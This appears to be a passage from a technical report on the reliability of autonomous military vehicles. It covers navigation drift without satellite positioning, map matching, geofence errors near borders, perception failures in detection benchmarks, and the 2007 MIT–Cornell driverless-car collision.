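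Visual odometry tracks distinctive points from one camera frame to the next and estimates how the camera moved. With a single camera, a small movement near the ground can produce the same images as a large one higher up, so engineers usually add an inertial unit to set the scale. *Lights Out* (Allen and Greeff, 2026) puts typical drift for such a system at 1 to 3 per cent of the distance travelled or more, which is 20 to 60 metres or more over 2 km. The software can remove drift when the vehicle returns to a place it has already seen, which does not happen on a one-way journey.

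Drift also depends heavily on the scenery. In *OrthoTrack* (2026), Dhaouadi, Bauer and colleagues ran DROID-SLAM, a learned odometry system, on two sets of drone video. Its error was 0.34 metres on simulated flights over Berlin and 104 metres on real flights elsewhere, even after the researchers used the true path to correct its scale and alignment. They attribute the larger error to the real flights' high altitude, from which the ground looks nearly flat and gives the software little information about depth. Flat farmland was also the hardest terrain for the laser and radar systems tested on *AgriLiRa4D* (2025), a set of recorded drone flights over fields, and errors there rose with altitude.

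One unusual remedy is to add visual features to the vehicle's surroundings. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, built a drone that drops markers on the ground or marks walls when its surroundings have too little texture. This cut position error by about 35 per cent in an indoor corridor, with five runs per set-up. In their simulations, flying more slowly also made the position estimate less likely to fail altogether.

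### A route 20 km from a frontier

Suppose a vehicle without satellite navigation follows a straight route parallel to a frontier 20 km away, and its heading is one degree off, towards the frontier. Its distance from the planned line is:

sideways error = distance travelled × sin(heading error)

After 1,000 km it is about 17 km off line, with less than 3 km to spare.

An odometer with 1 per cent drift is off by 8 km after 800 km. If the route runs parallel to the border, this error does not bring the vehicle closer to it, because the error lies along the direction of travel. The error matters when the route turns. Suppose the vehicle drives 800 km straight towards the border and should turn away 20 km short of it. If the odometer reads too low, the vehicle turns 8 km late, 12 km from the border.

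| Constant error | Distance before it uses up a 20 km margin |
|---|---|
| Heading off by 1 degree | 1,146 km |
| Heading off by 30 degrees | 40 km |
| Distance off by 1 per cent | 2,000 km |
| Distance off by 3 per cent | 667 km |

In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) measured compass heading errors as large as 30 degrees at a German airbase and found compasses unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete.

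Constant errors take the vehicle much further off line than random ones. A constant heading error of one degree puts it about 17 km to the side after 1,000 km. If the error has the same typical size but changes at random every 10 km, most of the deviations cancel, and the typical sideways error is 1.7 km. Regular position fixes limit the drift even when the error is constant. With a fix every 50 km, a one-degree error never takes the vehicle more than about 900 metres off line.

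### Matching camera images to a stored map

An aircraft can get such a fix without satellite navigation by comparing the view below it with stored aerial or satellite pictures. One common method is image retrieval, in which a network reduces each picture to a list of numbers and the software looks for the stored picture with the most similar list. Another is feature matching, in which a network matches distinctive points in the two pictures and the software calculates where the camera must have been for them to line up. Retrieval can search a large area but gives only a rough position, so many systems use it first and then match features. The error of a good match does not grow with the distance travelled.

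Sharma (2026), in *NGPS*, describes a complete system of this kind. It predicts where the drone should be, cuts a small square from the satellite picture around that point and looks for at least 20 matching features. It produces one or two fixes a second, and visual odometry fills the time between them. On five flights at heights of 60 to 150 metres, the position error was 2.94 metres, about 3.5 times better than with odometry alone. (This and the other single error figures below are root-mean-square values unless marked as medians. They give large errors extra weight.)

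OrthoTrack uses official aerial photographs and a model of surface heights. Its median error was 0.33 metres on ten simulated flights over Berlin, and its overall error was 1.51 metres on 20 real flights. However, Dhaouadi and colleagues made the map for the real flights from the same three-dimensional survey that came with those flights, so the map matched the scenery unusually well.

Retrieval becomes much less reliable as the search area grows. In *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, Terlizzi and Fathian (2026) flew a small drone seven times over the Denver area. A learned retrieval method found the right place to within 100 metres on five flights when it searched within 1 km, on two within 3 km and on none within 6 km. Their method uses one network to find buildings and another to line up successive images, then compares the pattern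 of the buildings with a map of building outlines. It succeeded on all seven flights within 9 km and on five within 12 km, with final errors of 4 to 41 metres. A drone whose position estimate has drifted over a flight of hundreds of kilometres may need to search an area at least as large as those in these tests.

Satellite pictures are much less useful close to the ground, because a drone among the trees sees trunks and walls where the pictures show treetops and roofs. Werner and colleagues flew below 25 metres in a German contest that banned satellite navigation. Three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously. Some teams tried satellite images, which were highly unreliable at that height. The winning drone used a laser scanner to measure the heights of trees and buildings and compared them with a stored height map. The matching step used no learned model. Over eight flights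 of 0.5 to 1.4 km, the drone's position errors were 5 to 13 metres, compared with 8 to 53 metres for odometry alone. The correction made the estimate slightly worse on two flights, but by less than the uncertainty in the true path, which had been reconstructed by hand.

The way researchers score these tests can hide the errors that matter most at a border. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) gives a mean error only for the parts of each flight where the error stayed below 50 metres. *DECO* (2026), by contrast, counts a failed match against the success rate.

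### Water, snow, darkness and destruction

A camera has almost nothing to match over open water. *Loc²* (2025), which matches street-level photographs to aerial views, includes a scene where finding the exact position over water was nearly impossible, and its researchers believe most such methods share the problem. In *VISTA* (2025), the methods used for comparison discarded the parts of the flight over water. The same tests compared flights along one path in different seasons, and those methods performed significantly worse the more the seasons differed.

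On a flight over Denver several days after a snowfall, the network mistook leftover patches of snow for buildings. The correct location briefly ranked first, lost that rank as the false buildings distorted the pattern, and regained it only later in the flight.

Trees hide the ground from a camera, but they give a laser scanner tall shapes to match. The largest improvement in the German contest, from 53 metres to 7, came on a forest flight. In open fields, the same drone relied mostly on odometry.

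At night, an ordinary camera picks up too few features. *Night-Voyager* (2025) uses streetlights as landmarks, which would not help a vehicle in a blacked-out town. Allen and Greeff used a thermal camera on a drone and trained a network to divide its images into classes such as buildings, paved ground and water. The software then aligned the edges between the classes with a three-dimensional map. Over 6.5 km of night flights at three sites, the position error was 2.18 metres, and it exceeded 5 metres for 6 per cent of images. Most of the large errors on one route came from three small areas with large uniform buildings or unclear shorelines. The figures exclude a fourth site, where the drone flew at only 50 metres and a single class filled so much of each image that alignment was unreliable.

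Allen and Greeff had also flown over each site in daylight on the same day to make the map. An army crossing a front would rarely have a map that fresh, and shelling can change the ground in hours. Dhaouadi and colleagues tested how a map's age affects accuracy by giving their system older photographs of Berlin. The median error was 0.65 metres with pictures from 2020, 2.3 metres with pictures from 2013 and 103 metres with pictures from 2011. Age was not the only cause of error. Tall buildings appear to lean in the 2016 pictures, which gave an error of 26 metres. The 2013 pictures had been corrected for this and gave a smaller error despite being older.

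This is weak evidence about a bombed city, because a peaceful city changes slowly. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) names disaster areas as places where buildings and terrain may no longer match the stored heights, but as a reason for the research, not a test result. Terlizzi and Fathian's method would probably also work less well in a bombed city, since it becomes less reliable when building outlines are missing or displaced.

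### The confident false match

If the vehicle finds no match, it has only dead reckoning. A match to the wrong place is more dangerous, because the vehicle acts on the false position. *Through the Lens of Doubt* (2025) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. In perceptual aliasing, places far apart look alike, so several candidates get high scores. With weak distinctiveness, the right place scores only slightly better than the others because the light, weather or viewing angle has changed. Comparing the best score with the next-best scores can reveal both, but only if the true place is among the candidates and scores reasonably well.

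When a vehicle estimates its position by matching its camera image to pictures in a map, the best match often comes from the wrong place. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) includes a case in which someone had moved the window blinds between an indoor robot's visits. The researchers chose a stretch where the map contained a picture of the right place, but the nine best matches all came from other places. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) reports low accuracy for every method tested when another place looked very similar to the true location.

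Counting matched features is not a reliable safeguard. In *To Match or Not to Match* (2025), researchers searched several image collections for the incorrectly matched pairs with the most matching features. Some of these pairs looked like the same place, although their recorded positions were more than 25 metres apart. The researchers suspect that many of the recorded positions were wrong, so the examples do not show how often different places look alike.

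A system that is usually accurate can occasionally misplace a vehicle by kilometres. Dhaouadi and colleagues tested OrthoLoC, an earlier system that treats each image separately, on one set of real flights. Its median error was 1.09 metres, but its root-mean-square error was 1,958 metres. An error of 20 km in one image out of every hundred would be enough to produce a root-mean-square error of about that size. Dhaouadi and colleagues trace the figure to occasional failures in calculating a position from matched points. These failures can occur without the system confusing two similar-looking places, but a vehicle that relied on the result would misjudge its position just as badly.

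The filter should reject such a fix, and whether it does depends on how long the vehicle has gone without a good one. A common rule accepts a fix only if it lies within three times the current uncertainty. With 1 per cent drift, the uncertainty after 20 km is 200 metres, so the filter rejects a false match 10 km away. After 400 km, the uncertainty is 4 km and the limit is 12 km, so the filter accepts the same match. It then updates the position:

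new position = old position + u² / (u² + r²) × (fix − old position)

Here u is the filter's uncertainty and r is the claimed error of the fix. If u is 4 km and r is 5 metres, the fraction is very close to 1, and the estimate moves the full 10 km to the wrong place. The uncertainty also falls to about 5 metres, so the filter rejects the camera's next correct match, which is 10 km from the estimate, as an error.

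Designers can limit the search to the area around the expected position. Allen and Greeff search 30 metres to each side, which excludes distant look-alikes. But with drift of 1 to 3 per cent, a vehicle could leave that area after only 1 to 3 km without a fix, and the search would then miss its true position. Werner and colleagues instead keep several possible positions until later views make one more likely, because look-alike places often split their drone's estimate into separate groups. In one test, the drone started with a position 32 metres wrong and reduced the error to about 4 metres once trees came into view. Waiting for more views can delay a reliable fix. In Denver, with a 6 km search, the correct place first ranked top after 39 stored images on average and stayed there only after 49.

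### Why a geofence does not catch the error

A geofence is a boundary stored in the vehicle's software, with an instruction to turn back, stop or land before reaching it. If the vehicle's estimated position is wrong, as it was for the drone over the wrong lake, the software checks the wrong position against the border, and the vehicle can cross without triggering the instruction.

On the route with a one-degree heading error, the autopilot keeps the estimated position exactly on the planned line. The geofence software therefore calculates a distance of 20 km to the border throughout the journey, even when the vehicle crosses it after 1,146 km. A 5 km warning zone would not trigger an alarm, because the estimated position never enters it. If an alarm did go off, the vehicle would navigate home from the same false position.

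A better geofence widens its margin as uncertainty grows. If drift is 1 per cent of the distance travelled and the margin is three times the uncertainty, the margin reaches 20 km after 667 km, and the vehicle must then find a reliable fix or turn away. This works for ordinary drift if the designers have estimated it honestly, but it fails after spoofing or a false match, because the filter's estimated uncertainty shrinks as the position becomes wrong, and the margin therefore shrinks too.

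Aviation engineers have a stricter standard, which they call integrity. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) explains that dangerously misleading positions must occur less often than a set limit. An average error in metres does not show that a system meets this limit. A system that makes one fix a second and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong will produce a bad fix about every three hours. The paper also describes how software can detect one kind of weak match. A painted line fixes an aircraft's position across the line but not along it, which the software can recognise because the match scores equally well at every point along the line. A straight road through a forest would create the same ambiguity for a drone.

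### When the stored border is wrong

A vehicle that estimates its position perfectly can still cross a border by mistake if its software stores the border in the wrong place. This can happen when a map uses an older coordinate system. Near Tokyo, the same latitude and longitude mark points about 450 metres apart in Japan's old and new systems. Software may also simplify a curved border into straight segments. If the border curves with a radius of 20 km and the segments are 10 km long, the stored line is up to about 625 metres from the real one. Some borders follow rivers, which can move, and treaties differ on whether the border moves with the river.

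In other places there is no agreed border for the vehicle to store. India and China have never agreed on a map of the whole Line of Actual Control between them, and North Korea rejects the sea boundary that South Korea enforces in the Yellow Sea. A programmer has to keep the vehicle out of the whole disputed area or choose one version of the line. If the programmer chooses one version, a vehicle that stays within its geofence may still cross the border that the neighbour recognises.

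Sea and air borders have no fence, road sign or change of landscape that a camera could recognise. A state's territorial sea can extend 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from a baseline that usually follows the low-water mark, and its airspace ends above the same limit. For a straight boundary, the software must use the treaty's definition, because the shortest path between two points can differ from the line that looks straight on a standard sea chart. At 60 degrees north, for two points 200 km apart on the same latitude, these lines are up to about 1.4 km apart.

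A drone that loses satellite navigation over open water can't rely much on visual odometry or map matching either, because the surface has few fixed features. If its inertial unit isn't accurate enough for a long flight, it may have to work out its movement from airspeed, compass heading and an estimate of the wind. An error of 3 metres a second in the wind estimate would put it about 11 km off course after an hour.

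## Laboratory tests of what makes trained perception fail

In laboratory tests, researchers run a trained model on stored images or drive a small robot over a chosen course, then compare the results across conditions such as day and night. People have usually labeled the objects in the images, so researchers can count errors that might go unnoticed in ordinary driving.

### How researchers score a detector

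A detector rarely draws its box exactly round an object, so a test needs a rule for what counts as a correct detection. Most use overlap, also called intersection over union:

overlap = area shared by the predicted and true boxes / total area the two boxes cover

A perfect match has an overlap of 1. Many tests accept a detection if its class is right and its overlap is at least 0.5. This standard is harsher for small objects. If the software draws a box 5 pixels too far to the left, a truck 100 pixels wide still has an overlap of 0.90, but a buoy 8 pixels wide has only 0.23. The test then counts the buoy as missed and the box as a false alarm, although a boat using this output would still know roughly where the buoy is.

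Two further scores count the errors:

precision = correct detections / all detections
recall = correct detections / all real objects

If a scene contains 50 trucks and the detector reports 45, of which 40 are correct, its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision removes this dependence by lowering the threshold and averaging the precision over all levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over all classes. A vehicle runs at one threshold, though, so its designers also need the precision and recall at that threshold.

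A detector can score well on average and still make the miss that causes a crash. Suppose a test set contains 990 cars in plain view and 10 under camouflage nets. A detector that finds every car in plain view and none under nets has a recall of 0.99, but it would fail every time in the accident with the two sleeping soldiers.

Scores that count pixels can be even more misleading. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a set of contests for software that could steer uncrewed boats. In one, the software had to label every pixel as water, sky or obstacle while running on a small on-board computer. The second-placed entry had a slightly higher average overlap with the correct labels than the winner, 94.4 per cent against 93.8. But it found only 56 per cent of moving obstacles, such as boats and swimmers, while the winner found 70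 per cent. Water and sky fill most of each image, and a swimmer 10 pixels across covers about 0.03 per cent of it, so missing the swimmer barely changes the average.

### Familiar and unfamiliar ground

Landmines lying on the surface are hard to detect because they are small and resemble stones or leaves. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) used photographs of such mines to measure how domain shift, a difference between training and test data, affects detectors. They trained 35 detectors from nine families on photographs from Italy of replicas or inert examples of two types of mine, then tested each detector on other Italian photographs and on photographs from the United States. All 35 had a lower mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detection accuracy, on the American photographs.

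| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, USA | Recall, Italy | Recall, USA | Precision, Italy | Precision, USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 0.918 | 0.459 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 0.932 | 0.883 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 0.901 | 0.859 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.764 | 0.361 | 0.911 | 0.978 |
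| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 0.928 | 0.540 |

These mAP figures use an overlap threshold of 0.5. An army that compared only the Italian scores would have chosen YOLOv12-Small, which missed 60 per cent of the mines in the American images. RF-DETR-Large missed about a third, but it was much slower, processing 22 images a second on a data-centre processor while YOLOv12-Small processed 401. Both models would probably run slower on a vehicle's own computer.

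D-FINE-XLarge failed in a way that would be hard to notice in the field. On the American images, its precision rose to 0.98 while its recall fell by more than half. Soldiers who checked its reports would find almost all correct and might conclude it was working well, although it was missing nearly two thirds of the mines.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. Within the YOLOv12 family, the medium version scored 0.519 on the American images and the largest scored 0.423. Lekhak and colleagues could not tell which difference between the countries lowered the scores, because the ground, vegetation, light, camera angle and appearance of the mines all changed together. They also tested only one transfer between countries, and they intend the detectors to support mine surveys, not to steer vehicles.

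A labeling error in the original benchmark made the problem look worse than it was. The labels for the two mine types were swapped in the American images, and five YOLOv8 detectors trained on that version had an average mAP of 0.101 on those images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the swap and rescored the same detections, the average rose to 0.350. After they revised all the labels and retrained the detectors, it was 0.429, compared with 0.875 on the Italian test images. The change of country therefore still reduced the score by about half.

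### Darkness and lost sensors

MAMMOTH, the network that chooses a path from colour, thermal and laser data, is one of the few systems here that researchers scored by their collisions. Kotian and colleagues let each system explore off-road areas for 40 minutes by day. Systems with more than a colour camera did the same at night. Separate daytime runs tested whether the robot could reach a place shown to it in a photograph.

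| System | Collisions per minute, day | Collisions per minute, night | Goals reached, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD (colour camera only) | 1.3 | no test | 17% |
| FlowNav (colour camera and depth estimated from it) | 2.0 | no test | 10% |
| NoMaD adapted to MAMMOTH's sensors | 1.6 | 1.5 | 25% |
| MAMMOTH | 0.7 | 0.8 | 33% |

MAMMOTH had fewer collisions at night than the camera-only systems had by day. It still hit something about 28 times in 40 minutes, or about once every 70 metres at the robot's average speed, and it failed to reach two goals out of three. The adapted NoMaD had extra sensors but no fewer collisions than the original, so the way a network combines the data seems to matter as well.

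The researchers also switched off sensors for 12 minutes at a time. Without the laser scanner, MAMMOTH's daytime rate rose from 0.7 to 1.2 collisions a minute. Removing the colour camera alone raised the daytime rate to 1.1 but left the night-time rate at 0.8. Turning off the thermal camera at night appeared to lower the rate from 0.8 to 0.5, but over 12 minutes that is about six collisions instead of ten, which could easily be chance. The evidence that the laser scanner helps is stronger. With the colour camera as the only perception sensor, the rate was 1.5 by day and 1.7 at night, and adding the laser scanner lowered both to 0.7.

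These tests switched sensors off completely. They did not cover a camera with mud on its lens, which keeps sending images that the network may go on using.

Night was also difficult in a boat contest that supplied colour, thermal and laser data together. Kiefer and colleagues compared daytime and night-time scores for the same software:

| Entry | Overlap on moving obstacles, day | Overlap on moving obstacles, night |
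|---|---|---|
| Winner | 78.8% | 35.4% |
| Second place | 70.3% | 7.4% |
| Third place | 60.7% | 13.5% |

The gap between the top two was fairly small by day and large at night. The winner had trained its software specifically for poor visibility. The daytime and night-time image sets also did not show identical scenes, so light was not the only difference between them.

Thermal cameras work without daylight, but distant objects still appear small in their images. In a contest to detect objects in thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters, 63 per cent of the marked objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winning software combined six models and reached an average precision of 0.83 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.63 for the organisers' simpler detector. It took two to three minutes per image, even on a data-centre processor. A boat moving at 10 metres a second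 would cover more than a kilometre in that time. The organisers' detector processed about 32 images a second.

### Rain, fog and dust

Fog, rain and snow affect each sensor differently, so the camera, laser scanner and radar may give conflicting readings of the same stretch of road. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for road vehicles, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how these conflicts affect the vehicle's decisions.

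*Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test of how dust affects perception software. A pickup truck drove back and forth in front of the cameras on an off-road track to raise dust. The researchers replaced clear images of the same place with dusty ones in steps. The software's overlap score tended to fall as the share of dusty images grew.

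That score averages clear and dusty images, so it does not show how badly the software performs in the few seconds when dust hides the vehicle ahead, which would matter most to a convoy driver. The experiment also covered rain and night, but not smoke. Smoke can block cameras and laser scanners, and some military smoke also blocks thermal cameras, so results for road dust may overstate how well the software would perform on a battlefield.

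### Floodwater, ditches and tall grass

Water can look like sky, mud or dry road, depending on the light, and often returns no laser pulse. For *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) recorded water by driving an instrumented car up to flooded roads at five sites around Brisbane, Australia. They trained a network to outline water at one site and tested it at the other four. Its overlap score was 87 per cent at the training site and between 7 and 31 per cent at the others. The 87 per cent was measured on the training images themselves, so it does not show how well the network would perform on new images of the same road.

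Two versions of an off-road terrain model scored between 0 and 23 per cent, perhaps partly because their closest label for water, "forbidden terrain", was not designed to mark water alone. A model built for urban floods scored higher at some sites, but never above 44 per cent.

All the methods had trouble with distant water. In one example, the network missed most of a flooded road from a moderate distance and outlined it well only at close range, when a fast vehicle might no longer be able to stop. Shadows and uneven road surfaces caused false alarms, which could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. Flooding also made it harder for software to match images to known places, which can affect localisation.

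Malone and colleagues gave an image full marks if it contained no water and the software reported none. This rewards software for avoiding false alarms, which matters on a road. But software that never reports water would also score 100 per cent on every dry image, so a test set with many dry roads could make it look safe.

Tall grass can lead a vehicle to avoid ground it could cross or to treat an obstacle as passable. In trials described in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a method that judged terrain by its shape treated grass and bushes as impassable, which left the robot with no path in one trial. A learned method called WayFASTER treated a log as ground the robot could cross, and in another trial the robot drove into rocks hidden under leaves. The paper's own method got the robot past the log in two of three attempts. In the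 third, a wheel struck the trunk and the robot's position estimate failed.

Grass can also hide an obstacle from the sensors. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) describes how a tracked robot with movable front flippers approached a log in tall grass. The laser pulses did not reach the ground, so the map showed the top of the grass and no log. One control method treated a gap in the grass as a drop and lowered the flippers, which slid under the log and trapped the robot. A second method, which did not use the map, drove the robot over the log, although such a method could also drive it into a real hole.

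The same researchers compared the robot's map with the true ground as the robot climbed over an obstacle. The map was much less reliable on the real robot than in simulation. Its largest error was five times greater, and the share of cells wrong by more than 10 centimetres was fifteen times greater.

Ditches remain difficult because the sensors receive little or no data from inside them. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) leaves ditches to future work for this reason. In the hardest simulated test, its software also failed to distinguish high grass from trees and rocks. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers a larger set of off-road recordings. It describes earlier sets as limited in size, variety or types of sensor, which helps explain why such weaknesses are hard to measure.

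### Generating rare scenes

Some dangerous scenes are so rare that a test fleet may never record them. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) tried to create such scenes. The lead author works at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The team started with photographs of a car, a truck or a drone, kept the object unchanged, and used an image generator to replace everything around it with a new scene, such as fog, snow or glare. At each step, the software adjusted the image to increase the detector's error.

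The detector failed on 6.58 per cent of the generated images. In 81 of the failure cases involving cars, the team counted 46 missed detections, 27 false alarms and 24 misclassifications, with some images containing more than one error. Misses often occurred in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain. Trees and roadside signs commonly led to false alarms, and a strip of road visible behind a car's roof could make the detector report a truck.

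The method searched for failures, so the figure of 6.58 per cent does not measure how often a detector would fail on real roads or how often these scenes occur. Some images contained odd road markings or unnatural objects, so a few failures may have come from flaws in the generated images. The results are more useful as a list of conditions to test with a real camera.

In the examples shown, the failures persisted when the team changed the car's colour or made it winter, and in video generated from a failed image. If real failures persist in the same way, the next frame will not reliably correct a vehicle's error.

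Zarei and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to explain the detector's errors using a map of the image regions that had influenced it. GPT-4o described the images well but usually reported problems where there were none. It correctly classified only 17 per cent of the car images without a failure as failure-free. Developers would still have to check its explanations.

### When sensor fusion passes on an error

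A second sensor can reduce these failures, but the benefit depends on how the vehicle combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in ten, independently of each other. If the vehicle stops when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only one in a hundred, but it also reacts to the false alarms of both. If it stops only when both report an obstacle, it misses nearly one in five. Fog can make both sensors miss the same object, which would raise the miss rate under the first rule above one in a hundred.

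Designers can instead rely on each sensor for the cases it handles best. Karnekar, Mandhane and Ramkumar (2026), in *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs via Failure-Mode-Aware Fusion*, did this for a small robot on construction sites. Its laser scanner could misclassify wet mud as firm ground, because both are flat, and a ramp as an obstacle. The robot therefore used the laser reading unless the camera label's confidence was high enough to override it.

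The team trained the camera software at one site and tested the whole system at another. They chose 51 cases by hand. In 40 of them, the laser reading was wrong and the combined system corrected it. In the other 11, the laser scanner correctly marked rocky ground as passable, but the camera software labelled it as debris. The combined system gave priority to any debris label with a confidence above 0.80, so the final map showed obstacles that did not exist.

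The training images contained too little rocky ground, and the camera software was wrong with high confidence. A confidence limit offers little protection against such errors. Under the same rule, the robot had also correctly avoided a large puddle, but only because the software had misclassified it as debris.

On a building site, a false obstacle may make the robot take a detour, but a missed obstacle would be more dangerous. Another part of the rule lets the label "flat road" erase an obstacle found by the laser scanner at a confidence of only 0.40. Karnekar and colleagues report no case in which this removed a real obstacle. But if the camera software mistook a concrete block for road, the rule could discard a correct laser reading, and the robot could miss the block. An army adopting such a design would need to test that case, along with dust and poor light, which this study left for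 later.

The team selected most of the 51 cases because the laser scanner had failed, so fusion's success rate of four in five among them is weak evidence of how often it works in ordinary driving.

### Patterns, camouflage and disguise

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model produce a wrong output. Since 2013, researchers have shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier assign high confidence to a wrong label. A model can therefore score well on ordinary photographs while relying on features that people would not use to recognise the object.

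Changing an image file is easier than fooling a moving camera, because a printed pattern has to keep working as distance, angle, light and focus change. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, a pattern half a metre wide is about 92 pixels wide at 10 metres but only 18 at 50 metres. Seen from 60 degrees to one side, it appears half as wide, and the fine detail may disappear. Many early printed patterns stopped working when the camera moved. Researchers have since made patterns that work over a wider range of views, but success against a still camera does not show how well a pattern would work against an approaching truck.

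A pattern only has to hide an object until the vehicle is too close to stop. At 10 metres a second, the truck in the earlier stopping example needs 15 metres to stop, so it will hit an object that the detector first finds closer than that.

The pattern also does not have to work in every frame. Suppose it hides an object in 80 per cent of frames, and the tracker reports an object only after three detections in a row. If the frames were independent, the tracker would have about an 11 per cent chance of reporting the object within two seconds at ten frames a second. Real frames are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

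Camouflage requires no knowledge of the detector, and a net can hide an object from many directions at once. Natural conditions caused similar failures in the landmine test, which included misses where shadows, plants or weak contrast obscured the target. These results do not give a failure rate for military camouflage, but they show that a detector can miss an object that carries no specially designed pattern.

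Disguise causes a perception system to misclassify an object rather than fail to detect it. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) considers uncrewed boats disguised as other vessels and evaluates a check on whether a vessel moves like the type it appears to be. Such a check might expose a supposed fishing boat travelling at high speed, but it would be less useful while the boat moved slowly.

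Defences recover some of the lost performance. Adding altered images to the training data helps against similar alterations, but it protects less against new kinds and often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Software that tries to clean an image before detection may work against a known pattern but fail once an opponent designs another to get around it. A laser scanner helps against flat prints, which do not change an object's shape, unless the fusion rule allows a mistaken camera label to override the laser reading. Run-time monitors may catch some of the remaining failures, but they can also make errors.

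### Why these scores are not accident rates

*Verti-Bench* notes that researchers can test off-road perception on recorded data but cannot test a vehicle's mobility that way. A recording does not change in response to the software's output. If a false alarm would have made the vehicle swerve, the next recorded image still shows the view from the original path.

A detector's score on single frames, even if reliable, does not determine the chance of a collision. Suppose a detector finds 70 per cent of obstacles in each frame, and a vehicle has ten frames in which to react. If every miss were independent, the chance of missing an obstacle in all ten would be about six in a million. If the same 30 per cent of obstacles stayed invisible throughout, the chance would be 30 per cent, although the detector's recall would be the same. The persistent failures in Zarei and colleagues' generated videos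 suggest that the estimate based on independent misses is far too optimistic for some scenes.

An accident rate also depends on what the vehicle meets and what happens after an error:

collisions per kilometre = obstacles in the path per kilometre × share missed until too late × share of those that nothing else prevents

A recorded test can help estimate the second term if it tracks each obstacle over time and records the distance at which the software first reports it. It cannot be used to estimate the first, because researchers choose which scenes to include and often favour difficult ones. The third depends on speed, brakes, other sensors and any person supervising. Kotian and colleagues counted real collisions, but their robot moved through cluttered woodland at 0.8 metres a second. A supply truck travelling at 10 metres a second would meet different obstacles and have far less time to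 respond.

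## Field trials and accidents in military testing

In a field trial, the vehicle's whole system runs together, from sensors to wheels, and an error changes what the vehicle does next. Field trials therefore give better evidence than tests on recorded images of whether a vehicle will hit something. But people usually stand by to stop the vehicle before a collision, and the organisers decide how much of the result to publish. The accident with the fullest public explanation happened in a race in 2007.

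### The MIT–Cornell collision

On 3 November 2007, DARPA's Urban Challenge put eleven driverless cars on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, along with cars driven by people. Each robot had to cover about 60 miles while obeying California's traffic code. A person in a chase car followed each robot and could pause it or cut its engine by radio. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos, a Land Rover, and Cornell's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, collided at little more than walking pace, but both finished the race.

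Three days later, MIT Technology Review (2007) reported that race officials had not determined which team was at fault. The two teams then compared their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructed the last minutes before the collision from both sides.

Skynet was turning at a junction lined with concrete barriers. Its software had set the lane boundaries so close together that the barriers took up much of the lane. The tracker then assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, creating a false obstacle, and Skynet braked hard. The tracker deleted the false obstacle after about two seconds, but the planner kept the limits it had set around the obstacle long enough to classify the lane as blocked, and then reversed the car almost to the stop line. On the second attempt, small errors in the laser readings made the turn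 look impossible again, and Skynet stopped and waited.

Talos approached Skynet from behind. A bug in Talos's map had made the lane 3 metres too wide on the left, so it drove past Skynet's chase car instead of queuing behind it. Talos's software classed Skynet as a cluster of stationary objects and planned a path around it. Just as Talos pulled out, a slight change in the laser readings made Skynet's path look clear, and Skynet moved off at 1.5 metres a second. Talos's software classed objects as moving only above 3 metres a second, and it left room ahead only of objects classed as moving. Talos therefore still treated Skynet as stationary and turned right across its front.

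Skynet's software perceived Talos just as poorly. The lasers on Skynet's sides scanned in a vertical plane and could not measure speed, and its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the narrow lane. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object one second before the impact but lost it half a second later, when it was too close for the sensors. Talos's planner detected that its path was blocked 0.55 seconds before the impact. Talos was travelling at about 2 metres a second, so it had roughly a metre in which to stop, and it was still moving at 1.5 metres a second when the cars touched.

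MIT's engineers set the speed limit so high to reduce false alarms. When a car drives past a gap, the piece of wall visible through it keeps changing, and in laser data this can look like another car moving on the far side. The team had earlier tried to recognise vehicles by their size and position in the lane, but gave this up after the software briefly lost a car at a junction, counted it as a new arrival when it reappeared, and sent Talos out of turn. Like raising a detector's confidence threshold, setting the limit at 3 metres a second reduces false alarms but causes more missed detections, in this case of slow vehicles.

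That choice had already led to a collision about an hour and a half earlier, between Talos and another team's car, Caroline. Caroline was also creeping forward, and Talos's software also treated it as a stationary object.

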